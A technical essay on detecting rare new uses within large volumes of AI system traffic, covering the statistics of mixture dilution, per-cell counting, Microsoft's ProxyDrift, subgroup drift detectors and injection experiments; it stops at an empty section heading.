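# Detecting small new uses within large volumes of AI traffic

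## Why a small new use disappears in overall statistics

Drift monitoring compares current requests to an AI system with earlier ones to find out whether people have started to use it differently. This matters commercially because a model tuned on last year's questions may answer this year's badly. It also matters for safety because any judgement that a system is safe enough rests on assumptions about how people will use it.

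Engineers in some fields write that assumption down. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed that AI developers borrow the "operational design domain" from automated driving, which describes the operating conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. An assessor then looks for hazards within those conditions. Khlaaf argued that nobody had defined such conditions for general-purpose models, and that these models had so many possible applications that evaluating their risks was intractable. Safety cases also depend on defined conditions. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines an AI safety case as a structured, evidence-based rationale that a system in a specific setting is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case in safety-critical industries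 covers a system's whole life, from early development to decommissioning. If nobody notices that the setting has changed, the safety case will no longer describe the actual deployment.

A small new use is hard to notice, mostly because of scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed traffic at billions of queries a day. It presents a method for extrapolating from a small test to a much larger deployment. When the method extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, its forecasts of misuse risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But it assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct a mismatch, but not one that develops over time. A use that nobody had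 thought of at launch is a mismatch of that kind. Practitioners report the same difficulty in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which resulted from three workshops on monitoring that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. The report lists the setting of baselines and thresholds as a gap and the detection of drift as a barrier.

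Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to a new and dangerous use. A service that receives a billion requests a day would get 10,000 of these, enough to do harm but far too few to show in a chart of total traffic. A *subpopulation* is a group of requests that share a use, a topic or a kind of user. Its *prevalence*, ε, is its share of all traffic. The *reference sample* is the earlier traffic that a monitor treats as normal.

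### Has anything changed, where, and does it matter?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets three goals for a monitor: to detect a shift from as few examples as possible, to characterise it by picking out typical examples, and to give some guidance on whether it is harmful. A method that meets one of these goals may not help with the others.

An *aggregate drift statistic* is a single number that measures how far new traffic as a whole differs from the reference sample. It shows only whether traffic has changed, and a large consumer service's traffic is always changing. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. In France and Czechia, people over 35 increased their share of messages by more than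 ten percentage points in a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A shift of one percentage point is a thousand times as large as a use that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the total, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging a popular new image tool will also fail to flag a dangerous use that small.

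To find where traffic has changed, a monitor has to divide it into groups. It usually starts by turning each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A *cell* is a region or cluster of the embedding space whose requests the monitor counts over time. Research on model errors uses the related term *slice* for a coherent subset of the data, usually one on which a model does worse than average.

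Averages hide changes in performance just as they hide changes in use. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may mean little clinically, but it could also come from accuracy that is twenty points lower for a tenth of the patients and the same for the rest.

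Counts alone cannot show whether a change matters. A cell of chemistry questions may double in size because of a school assignment, so a person or another model has to read examples to judge.

### How mixing dilutes the signal

Let P be the distribution of ordinary traffic and Q the distribution of requests from the new use. New traffic then follows a mixture of the two, R:

R = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Statisticians who study rare signals start from this model. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, treat it in a general form, and one of their motivating cases is disease surveillance, where health authorities want to discover an outbreak while few people are infected. Subtracting P from both sides gives

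R − P = ε(Q − P)

so the difference between new and old traffic is the difference between the new use and ordinary use, multiplied by ε.

A standard measure of such a difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Between new and old traffic, it equals ε times the total variation distance between Q and P. That distance never exceeds 1, so the distance between new and old traffic is at most ε. Suppose the new use makes up 1 in 100,000 requests, and an analyst checks whether each request mentions a certain chemical. The new use can change the share of "yes" answers by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, and the same limit applies to any other yes-or-no question about a request.

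The same happens to averages of embeddings. The mean embedding of new traffic differs from the old mean by ε times the gap between the mean of Q and the mean of P. A more powerful relative of this comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples and implicitly places each example in a much larger space, and it measures the distance between the two means in that space. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, explain its appeal: with a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can reveal any change at all. It still shrinks in proportion to ε, because it is a distance between means. (Some authors, Rabanser and colleagues among them, use the squared distance, which shrinks as ε².)

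Against this tiny signal stands sampling noise. Two samples of perfectly ordinary traffic never have exactly the same mean, and the typical gap between them falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of requests. Write d for the distance between the mean of Q and the mean of P, and σ for the spread of ordinary requests. The shift equals the noise when

εd ≈ σ/√n, or n ≈ (σ/εd)²

If d and σ are of similar size, n is about 1/ε². For ε = 1 in 100,000, that is ten billion requests, of which 100,000 belong to the new use. At that volume, the signal only equals the noise. A signal of five standard deviations requires 25 times as much traffic, or 250 billion requests.

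A better embedding can raise d relative to σ and so reduce the traffic needed, perhaps by a lot, but halving ε still quadruples it. The kernel test is not especially wasteful, either. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes its own kernel test as rate-optimal, meaning that it keeps some power against shifts that shrink as the samples grow, and that this power approaches certainty as the shifts become larger relative to the noise. For prevalences between 1/n and 1/√n, Cai and Wu report that most tests built on moments, such as means and variances, have no power in the classic version of the problem. With a billion requests, 1/√n is about 1 in 32,000, so a use at 1 in 100,000 falls inside the range where averages fail, though other kinds of test may succeed.

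The MMD compares a subgroup's contribution to the overall average, so a small subgroup has little effect on it. Singh and colleagues avoid this dilution by dividing by the subgroup's size, which keeps a large change in a small subgroup large. However, the noise then depends on the number of examples in the subgroup, which is also small. This trade-off works very well for AI traffic, as long as the subgroup is the right one.

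### Counting one cell

If a cell normally holds 1 in 100,000 requests and the new use doubles that share, the cell will hold about 50 of 2.5 million requests instead of the expected 25. Counts of rare independent events have a standard deviation close to the square root of their mean, which here is 5, so the excess of 25 is five standard deviations. Detecting the new use this way takes 2.5 million requests, compared with 250 billion using the overall average.

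Counting within a small cell reduces the number of requests needed because it leaves out the noise of unrelated traffic. If the cell normally holds a share p of all requests, and a new use with a share ε falls entirely within it, an excess of five standard deviations takes about 25p/ε² total requests. The table applies this formula to a new use that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests, with a slight correction for the largest cell.

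| Normal share of traffic in the cell | Requests needed for five standard deviations | Requests from the new use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 250 billion | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 billion | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 million | 25 |

The right-hand column probably matters most for safety, since it shows how many times people used the system in the new way before the alarm. A cell that covers half of all traffic does no better than the overall average.

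Five standard deviations is a high threshold, and raising a threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts. *Detection power* is the probability that a method raises an alarm when a real shift of a given size is present. The *false positive rate* is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. In the example, an alarm at 50 requests has a false positive rate of about seven in a million, but its power is only about one half, because the count averages 50 when the new use is present and often falls below that. An alarm at 40 requests has a power of about 94% and a false positive rate of about three in a thousand. These figures come from an idealised model in which requests are independent. To measure the power of a real detector, researchers use an *injection test*, in which they add a known number of shifted examples to normal data and record how often the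 detector raises an alarm.

This only works if someone is already watching the right cell. A monitor that watches many cells needs a stricter threshold, because each cell adds a chance of a false alarm. The cell must also match the new use closely. If the new requests are spread evenly over ten cells of the same size, each cell grows by only 10%, and it takes 250 million requests to produce an excess of five standard deviations in any one of them.

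The baseline also has to be accurate. If the monitor estimates the expected 25 from a reference sample no larger than the new one, the estimate itself has an error of about 5, and the excess drops from five standard deviations to about three and a half. A larger reference sample solves this problem, but it doesn't help when the baseline itself changes. Suppose the ordinary level of the cell varies by a fifth from week to week, with school terms or the news. A doubling is then never more than five times the usual variation, however much traffic the monitor sees, and a real rise of 20% can't be distinguished from a normal weekly change.

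### Prevalence and separability

How hard a subpopulation is to find depends on its prevalence and its *separability*, which is how easily a monitor can tell its members from ordinary traffic in the representation it uses. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes the statistical version of this problem in terms of two corresponding quantities, the fraction of measurements that carry a signal and the strength of the signal in each. The paper divides the combinations of these quantities into three regions, where detection is relatively easy, possible but only with a good method, or impossible with any method.

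Koch and colleagues showed how much separability can vary when prevalence is fixed. They compared a mixed set of retinal photographs with sets drawn entirely from one subgroup, using a test that first trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. With 30 photographs from each set and a false positive rate of about 5%, the test detected a shift to patients with other diseases every time and a shift to lower image quality 73% of the time. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, and the test detected a shift to female patients 28% of the time.

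How easily a group can be separated also depends on the representation as much as on the group. When Koch and colleagues reduced the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels a side, the power to detect the shift in sex with 100 photographs fell from 78% to 8%, while the power to detect the shift in other diseases stayed at 100%. Text embeddings lose detail too. If an embedding puts a dangerous request right next to a harmless one on the same subject, a growing threat will be hard to distinguish from growing interest in the subject using a count of cells.

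Detection is easiest when ordinary traffic never contains anything like the new requests, because a single example is then enough to reveal the new use. If 1 in 100,000 requests belongs to the new use, a monitor that checks 300,000 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This situation suits *outlier detection*, which scores each request by itself and flags those that look unlike anything in the reference sample.

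Many new uses will consist of requests that look ordinary one at a time. One request for help with the manual of a water-pump controller is ordinary, but a few hundred in a week, where twenty used to be normal, may be a new use. *Group detection* looks for this change in numbers. Koch and colleagues describe it formally as a subgroup shift, in which every new example lies within the range of the old data and only the proportions have changed. They conclude that outlier detection is unsuitable for the task because no individual example is atypical. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be the better tool when only a tenth of the data has shifted, but most of their shifts altered the images themselves, with noise or rotation for example, so an outlier detector could find something odd in a single image.

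Even when a new use produces unusual requests, scoring requests one at a time can produce mostly false alarms because there is so much ordinary traffic. On a service with a billion requests a day, an outlier detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests raises about ten million false alarms a day. If it also caught all 10,000 requests from the new use, about one flagged request in a thousand would come from that use.

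## An overall drift score in production: Microsoft's ProxyDrift

Microsoft runs a drift monitor called ProxyDrift in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Compliance rules keep queries, answers and documents inside the production environment, so the engineers who improve the product can't read users' requests. They test new versions on collections of sample requests, called evaluation sets, and need to know whether the samples still resemble real use. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how ProxyDrift compares the samples with real use without anyone reading users' requests.

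### From a request to a score

ProxyDrift labels each interaction on 21 fixed dimensions, each with its own list of allowed values. A language model inside the production environment assigns the 17 that call for judgement, such as the user's intent (25 values), the formality of the request or the expected length of the answer. Software measures the other four directly: the length in characters and in words, the language, and the types of attached files. A request for a stern letter to a supplier might get the labels Document Creation, Letter, Formal, Negative and Business Economics. Only the labels leave the production environment. Daily jobs then calculate the share of traffic with each label and count how often each pair of labels occurs together.

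ProxyDrift then compares live traffic with an evaluation set, one dimension at a time. Let T be the list of category shares in live traffic, S the same list for the evaluation set, and M the average of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* is

D(T, S) = √( [½ KL(T‖M) + ½ KL(S‖M)] / ln 2 )

where KL(T‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of t × ln(t/m) over all categories, with t and m the category's shares in T and M. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no category in common. A 50–50 split and a 60–40 split are about 0.085 apart. Levit and colleagues chose this measure because it reacts strongly when one side uses a category heavily and the other never does.

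To make distances comparable between dimensions, ProxyDrift shuffles the evaluation set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score of a dimension is

a = max(0, 1 − D(T, S) / average shuffled distance)

so 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffling. Levit and colleagues call this a permutation baseline, but it isn't a permutation test in the usual statistical sense. Such a test would shuffle individual requests between the two samples to find out how large a distance chance alone produces, and that would give a false positive rate. Shuffling categories doesn't. It also has an odd consequence when live traffic is evenly spread. If traffic splits 50–50 and the evaluation set 51–49, shuffling can only produce 49–51, which is just as far away, and the score is 0.

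Finally, ProxyDrift combines the 21 scores. Experts give each dimension a weight w for its importance. The program takes the dimensions in descending order of weight times entropy (a measure of how much the labels vary) and multiplies each weight by a discount

g = max(0, 1 − 0.8r)

Here r is the dimension's overlap with the dimensions already processed. It equals the sum of the dimension's mutual information with each of them, divided by its own entropy. Mutual information measures how much one label reveals about another. A dimension with r = 0.5 keeps 60% of its weight. Word count nearly repeats character count, so it should keep very little weight if character count has already been processed. The overall score is the weighted average Σgwa / Σgw. Levit and colleagues call a score above two thirds good and one below one third bad.

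### How well it serves its purpose

The existing hand-made evaluation set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026. Levit and colleagues built synthetic sets of about 1,000 label records from production statistics. These scored 0.897 when the sampler drew each dimension independently and 0.917 when it accounted for links between dimensions. A language model then turns such records into written requests.

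The old set apparently overstated the Excel agent's quality. When a language model graded the agent's work from 1 to 5, accuracy was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, and reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. The synthetic requests seem realistic enough, which matters because unrealistic ones could explain part of the drop. Another model told synthetic requests from human ones only 54% of the time, or 65% when it had a list of clues.

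The score of about 0.9 mostly confirms that the sampler works, since it compares the synthetic records with the same shares from which the sampler drew them. It may also be close to the best possible result for a set of that size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out how large the Jensen–Shannon measure becomes by chance when nothing has changed. In ProxyDrift's units, the squared distance averages

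(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) / (8 ln 2)

for B categories and samples of n and m examples. A perfect sample of 1,000 records would therefore lie about 0.03 from live traffic on a dimension with 6 categories, and about 0.07 on one with 25. If the shuffled distance is around 0.5, that gives alignments of roughly 0.94 and 0.87. Levit and colleagues attribute the conditional sampler's extra 0.02 to the links it preserves. However, each alignment depends only on the shares within one dimension, and they report a single score per sampler, so the difference could be chance.

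ProxyDrift looks useful for its intended purpose, because it exposed a badly unrepresentative test set and replaced it with a much better one. But representative test sets cover rare uses poorly. A perfectly random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no examples of a use that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests.

### What one request in 10,000 does to the distance

Suppose that live traffic matches the evaluation set exactly until a new use appears with ε = 1 in 10,000. If the new requests fill a category that was empty, that category's share is ε in live traffic, 0 in the evaluation set and ε/2 in the average. It contributes ε ln 2 to KL(T‖M). The changes in the other categories almost cancel out, so

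D ≈ √(ε/2) = √0.00005 ≈ 0.007

If the new requests instead join a category that already holds a share p of traffic, the terms proportional to ε cancel and only much smaller ones, proportional to ε², remain under the square root:

D ≈ ε √( (1 − p) / (8p ln 2) )

For p = 10%, this is about 0.00013, some 55 times smaller.

| Category's share before the new use | Jensen–Shannon distance after it |
|---|---|
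| 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 0.0013 |
| 1% | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.00013 |
| 30% | 0.00006 |

Ordinary changes easily exceed most of these distances. If the 10% category grows to 10.1% because of a busy week in accounting, the distance is 0.0014, eleven times what the new use produces in that category. The overall score dilutes the effect of the new use further. When the shuffled distance is 0.5 and only one of 21 equally weighted dimensions changes, the new use lowers the overall score by about 0.0007 if its category was empty and by about 0.00001 if the category held 10%.

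Sampling noise depends on what the monitor compares. On a dimension with 25 categories, noise alone produces a distance of about 0.003 between two samples of a million requests, so 100 requests in a previously empty category would stand out. But ProxyDrift compares production with an evaluation set. If that set has 1,000 items, the noise is about 0.07, ten times the effect of those 100 requests.

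Real evaluation sets also differ somewhat from traffic at the start. If the distance is already 0.1, filling an empty category raises it only to 0.10025. A new use can even improve the score. If a category holds 12% of the evaluation set and 10% of traffic, a harmful use that falls there brings the two shares closer together. Since ProxyDrift generates new evaluation data every week from production statistics, a use that grows slowly may never create a gap. Levit and colleagues report no injection test or false positive rate, which is understandable for a tool with a different purpose, but ProxyDrift's ability to detect small new uses remains unmeasured.

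### Why new uses land in full categories

Designers of a fixed schema choose categories to cover the traffic they know about and usually add "Other" for the rest, so empty categories are rare. Most of ProxyDrift's dimensions describe the form of a request, such as its tone, length or file format. Only one describes its subject matter, with 21 values as broad as Engineering and Law Legal. A request for an extortion letter could easily receive the same five labels as the stern letter to a supplier.

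Much larger uses disappear in the same way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations with OpenAI's fixed list of 24 topics. Four broad groups of topics covered about 81% of them, and the largest group, Practical Guidance, covered 28.8%. They also used an algorithm to group the conversations without a fixed list, and found uses with no counterpart in OpenAI's taxonomy. One was advice on earning money online, which made up nearly 6% of conversations in India and Pakistan, a rate hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000. That share is probably higher than in the general population, because the volunteers did paid online tasks.

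Labelling errors further reduce the effect of a new use because they fill categories that should be empty. In *ShareChat* (2025), a language model that sorted chatbot messages into fixed topics agreed with human labels 82% of the time on a test of 100 messages. If a classifier wrongly puts 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests into an otherwise empty category, the effect of the new use falls from 0.007 to 0.0013.

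Levit and colleagues looked for such errors by turning labels into a written request and then labelling that request. Common emotions usually came back unchanged, but rarer ones such as Curiosity and Uncertainty tended to come back as Neutral. They then revised the schema, partly by merging values that the model confused and dropping dimensions that carried little signal, which cut the average mismatch from 0.282 to 0.158. These changes make labels more consistent, but they can also remove the fine distinctions that would set a small new use apart.

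Fixed lists are still spreading. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default*, a separate Microsoft feature began sorting the work of some customers' staff and AI agents into a predefined four-level list of use cases in November 2026. Microsoft says the results are a way to see trends and advises against using them to audit individual interactions.

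### What single values and pairs of labels recover

ProxyDrift also examines labels individually, comparing the thumbs-up rate for requests with each label to the overall rate. Like the method of Singh and colleagues, this avoids dilution. Across 5,293 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-down to 93% of requests labelled Frustration. Requests for summaries received a thumbs-up 51% of the time, against 27% overall. However, Levit and colleagues elsewhere give the positive share in the same data as 70.5%, which would make 51% below average.

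In a related analysis, engineers added labels for spreadsheet features such as formulas and filters, and found somewhat more complaints about questions that depended on those features. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, was receiving a version of each spreadsheet that left out some information about them. Restoring that information fixed 8 of 20 sampled complaints.

This is a good way to find groups of dissatisfied users, but people with a dangerous use may be satisfied. The ratings may also miss that use, since 5,293 interactions would contain on average half a request from a use that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests. Counting the label's share of all traffic requires no ratings but doesn't help much in a large category. Among a million requests, a 10% category holds about 100,000, give or take 300 by chance, and the new use adds only 90.

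The stored counts of label pairs are more promising. ProxyDrift's 172 values form about 13,700 pairs across dimensions. If the new use falls on a pair that normally occurs 100 times in a million requests, it doubles that count, an excess of ten standard deviations. But the drift score uses these counts only to work out how much the dimensions overlap, so a rare new combination of common labels barely affects it. An alarm on every pair, set at three standard deviations, would produce about 18 false alarms a day even with ideal random variation.

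ProxyDrift uses the pair counts to generate evaluation data. Its conditional sampler keeps 20 of the 210 possible links between dimensions, choosing those that together carry the most mutual information, and draws each label according to one other label. When the data for a label are thin, the sampler shrinks them towards the average of all traffic:

share used = (1 − γ) × observed share + γ × average share

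The coefficient γ is the square root of a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference from the average at least this large by chance. A p-value of 0.04 gives γ = 0.2, and a p-value of 0.25 gives γ = 0.5. If there are fewer records than categories, γ is 1. For example, if the sampler draws intent, which has 25 values, according to subject, and one subject appears in only 20 records, the sampler uses the average mix of intents for that subject instead of the mix in those 20 records.

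This prevents the sampler from treating coincidences as patterns, but it also turns rare uses into ordinary requests with an unusual label. More data helps if the new use has a rare label to itself, since a million requests would include 100 from that use, enough to preserve a distinctive pattern. If those 100 share their label with 100,000 other requests, the others determine the pattern.

### The cost of finer categories

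With a longer list of categories, a new use would be more likely to land in a small one. More categories also add noise, but the signal grows faster. Suppose the categories in a dimension are equally common, and a new use that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests falls into one of them. Going from 10 categories to 1,000 multiplies the squared distance by about 110 but its random variation by only about ten. Each sample then needs about 45 million requests, rather than about 470 million, for a shift of five standard deviations.

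That gain depends on large samples and accurate labels. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected examples per category, so an evaluation set of 1,000 supports at most 200 categories. They warn that using too few categories can hide real shifts and using too many makes false alarms more common. A language model would also have to tell 1,000 categories apart reliably, and Levit and colleagues had to merge values even on much shorter lists.

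Finer categories also reveal more about the people in them. ProxyDrift relies on its labels being too general to identify anyone, and this protection weakens as the labels get more specific. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee called differential privacy, which means the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. The system, built at Google, adds random noise to the size of each group of conversations and skips groups whose noisy size falls below a threshold. The noise doesn't shrink with the group, so it hardly affects a group of 100,000 but can hide a group of ten.

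Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a fixed schema of 21 yes-or-no features. They excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, so a use that made up less than 1 in 42,000 of the sample could not appear as a cluster of its own. Because the threshold is a fixed number of conversations, it would exclude only uses rarer than 1 in 20 million in a sample of a billion.

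## How small a shift can standard detectors find? Injection experiments

Researchers have run injection tests on many drift detectors. Most of the injected groups were far larger than 1 in 10,000, but the results show how quickly detection power falls as a group shrinks.

Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or all of a set of small images and recorded how often each detector raised an alarm, with the false positive rate set at 5%. Their best detector ran the images through an existing classifier and compared the classifier's outputs, one class at a time, with those for the reference sample. When 10% of the images had changed, it detected the shift 25% of the time from 100 images, 54% from 1,000 and 66% from 10,000. When all of them had changed, the detection rates were 64%, 84% and 86%.

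One of their shifts more closely resembles a change in use, because it only removed some images from one class and left the rest unaltered. They tested three fractions, the smallest of which was a tenth of the class, or about 1% of all images, since there were ten classes. Averaged over the three fractions, the detector found the shift 7% of the time from 100 images and 70% of the time from 10,000.

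The tests also detected a shift that nobody had injected. In a widely used collection of handwritten digits, the training and test sets are supposed to be interchangeable, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was harmless, but ordinary data are rarely as uniform as the theory requires, so a detector with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can raise many more alarms in practice.

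### Drift in one subgroup of loan applicants

Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, tested groups smaller than 10%. They used the Agrawal generator, a program that invents loan applicants with nine attributes, such as salary, age and zip code, and approves or rejects each one according to a rule. To create drift, they replaced the rule with a different one, but only for applicants in a randomly chosen subgroup. In batch t, an applicant in the subgroup faced the new rule with probability

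p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − 100)/100))

so the change built up gradually and was half complete at batch 100. Everyone else kept the old rule.

The subgroups ranged from 1% to 100% of applicants. For each size, Giobergia and colleagues ran 100 experiments, half of them without any drift. In each experiment they trained a simple decision tree on 10,000 applicants and then gave it 200 batches of 1,000. Four standard detectors monitored the tree's mistakes:

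- DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its earlier level.
- EDDM measures how far apart successive errors are, which should make it better at noticing gradual changes.
- HDDM compares older and newer data, using a mathematical bound on how far an average can stray by chance.
- FHDDM applies the same kind of bound to shorter windows.

All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of applicants or more, and none was satisfactory below that. The false positive rate hardly depended on subgroup size, so the detectors failed on small subgroups by missing shifts. As the subgroup grew, DDM improved first and EDDM last.

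The 10% limit probably comes from the detectors and their settings, because the data contain enough information to do better. In one example, the tree's accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup making up 2% of the data, which lowered its overall accuracy by about two points. Overall accuracy would differ by about 1.8 points between the first 50 batches and the last 50, while chance would typically produce a difference of at most 0.3 points. A detector that compared long stretches of data could easily find this drop, as long as nothing else changed.

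A bigger problem for AI traffic is that these detectors need labels that show whether each prediction was right. A lender eventually finds out who repaid a loan, but nobody supplies the correct answer to most chatbot requests. Even with labels, the detectors could miss a dangerous new use, because a model may answer those requests well. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a monitor without labels can detect drift that involves the inputs. A new use changes the inputs, so a monitor can look for it without labels, but not with these four detectors. The benchmark also didn't test detection by counting, since the subgroup's share of applicants never changed.

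When labels are expensive, a monitor can choose which examples to have labelled. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) tested this with drift in 1% of the input space. In one simple setting, an alarm took an average of about 120 steps when the change was as large as the random noise, and 18 steps when it was three times as large.

### Monitoring 192,099 subgroups separately

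The same research team then built DriftInspector, which monitors each subgroup separately. The program first lists every combination of attribute values that covers at least 1% of the training data (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024, *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*). It found 192,099 such subgroups, many of them overlapping, in 48,842 census records, and 26,597 in 205,599 annotated photographs of faces.

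For each subgroup, the program counts right and wrong predictions, r and w, in a reference window and in the current one. It estimates the accuracy in each window as μ = (r + 1)/(r + w + 2), works out the variance ν of that estimate, and calculates

t = |μ_ref − μ_cur| / √(ν_ref + ν_cur)

The detector raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 for any subgroup. If the 192,099 subgroups varied independently, a threshold of 3 would produce about 520 false alarms per comparison, and a threshold of 5 would produce about 0.1.

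To test the program, Giobergia and de Alfaro flipped labels in the census data and blurred photographs, each time within one subgroup. They compared it with seven detectors that monitor overall accuracy. These are averages over subgroups of all sizes:

| Detector | Drifts missed, census | Drifts missed, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.8% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 12.1% |
| ADWIN (compares windows of varying length) | 45.4% | 24.3% |

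DriftInspector's false positive rate was 1.6% on the census data and zero on the photographs. Another detector, Page-Hinkley, missed slightly fewer drifts in the photographs but raised a false alarm in 57% of the experiments without drift.

DriftInspector also helps locate the change. In one experiment, the subgroup with the blurred photographs ranked 17th out of 26,597, and many of the subgroups ranked above it were parts of it.

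A small subgroup still has to change a lot to be detected. A window of census data holds about 4,100 records, so a subgroup of 1% has about 41. If the model's accuracy on those 41 falls from 85% to 15%, t is about 8.6. If accuracy falls only to 60%, t is 2.5, which is too low to raise an alarm.

The program takes 0.012 seconds per record when it tracks subgroups down to 1%, about a hundredth of the time the next fastest method needs for the same task. With a minimum of 10%, it takes 0.0004 seconds. At 0.012 seconds each, processing a billion requests a day would require about 140 computers like the one in the test. Tracking smaller subgroups would require more computers, because the number of combinations rises steeply.

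A provider could probably handle that, but the minimum subgroup size is a more serious obstacle. Giobergia and de Alfaro consider it pointless to monitor a subgroup that has no training examples, such as men more than 100 inches tall. That makes sense for tracking accuracy, but a new use of an AI system may have no earlier examples either. The program would monitor it only as part of larger subgroups. A use that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests would be at most a thousandth of even the smallest subgroup.

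### Changes in the mix of patients

Koch and colleagues compared three tests that need no labels for the new data. The first trains a neural network to tell new images from reference images, then applies it to unseen images from both sets. The test reports a shift if the network's average score differs between the sets by more than it does when the images are shuffled at random between them. The second test learns a kernel that maximizes the MMD between the two sets. The third, which worked best for Rabanser and colleagues, uses the outputs of the medical model being monitored.

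The classifier-based test performed best. With 100 retinal photographs, it detected a shift to lower image quality 100% of the time, compared with 22% for the kernel test and 24% for the third test. The third test can detect only changes that affect the medical model's predictions, so it did better when the new patients had other eye diseases.

A later study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), used 130,486 retinal photographs and varied the amount of training data. The table shows the power of the classifier-based test in both studies at a false positive rate of about 5%.

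| New photographs come only from | Training data | 10 new photographs | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Full set | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 1,000 | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower-quality images | Full set | 16% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower-quality images | 1,000 | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Female patients | Full set | 7% | 58% | 78% | 100% |
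| Female patients | 1,000 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

With 1,000 training photographs, the test raised an alarm for the shift to female patients about 5% of the time, which is what chance alone would produce. With 30,000, it detected that shift 79% of the time from 500 new photographs. The monitor therefore needs more new data than the final test uses, because it also has to collect enough to learn the difference.

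Images too poor to interpret were much easier to detect, because the reference sample contained none. About 100 photographs for training and 50 for testing were enough to detect them. In the other shifts, only the proportions changed, so outlier detection wouldn't help.

In almost all of these experiments, the new data came entirely from one subgroup. Koch and colleagues also tested weaker shifts by making lower-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to be drawn. But these images already made up about 40% of the data, so even a factor of five raises their share to about 77%. The classifier-based test detected that shift reliably, which is little evidence that it could detect a group that grows from nothing to 1 in 10,000.

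The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε², as it does for other averages, so we can extrapolate roughly. If 100 photographs are enough when all of them have lower quality, a shift that affects 1% of photographs needs about a million, and one that affects 1 in 10,000 needs about 10 billion. A classifier that learned to give almost all ordinary examples the same score would need fewer, because it would remove most of the noise, but it would have to learn this from new data in which 9,999 out of 10,000 examples are ordinary.

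Classifiers can also help find the examples behind a shift. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) describes an example as drifting if the probability that it comes from the new period differs from that period's share of all the data. If the two samples are the same size and one cell's share doubles, this probability rises from one half to two thirds for requests in that cell and stays close to one half elsewhere.

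A weekly test with a false positive rate of 5% would raise two or three false alarms a year, which a medical manufacturer could investigate. Real but harmless shifts would cause additional alarms.

### Detectors that ignore prevalence on purpose

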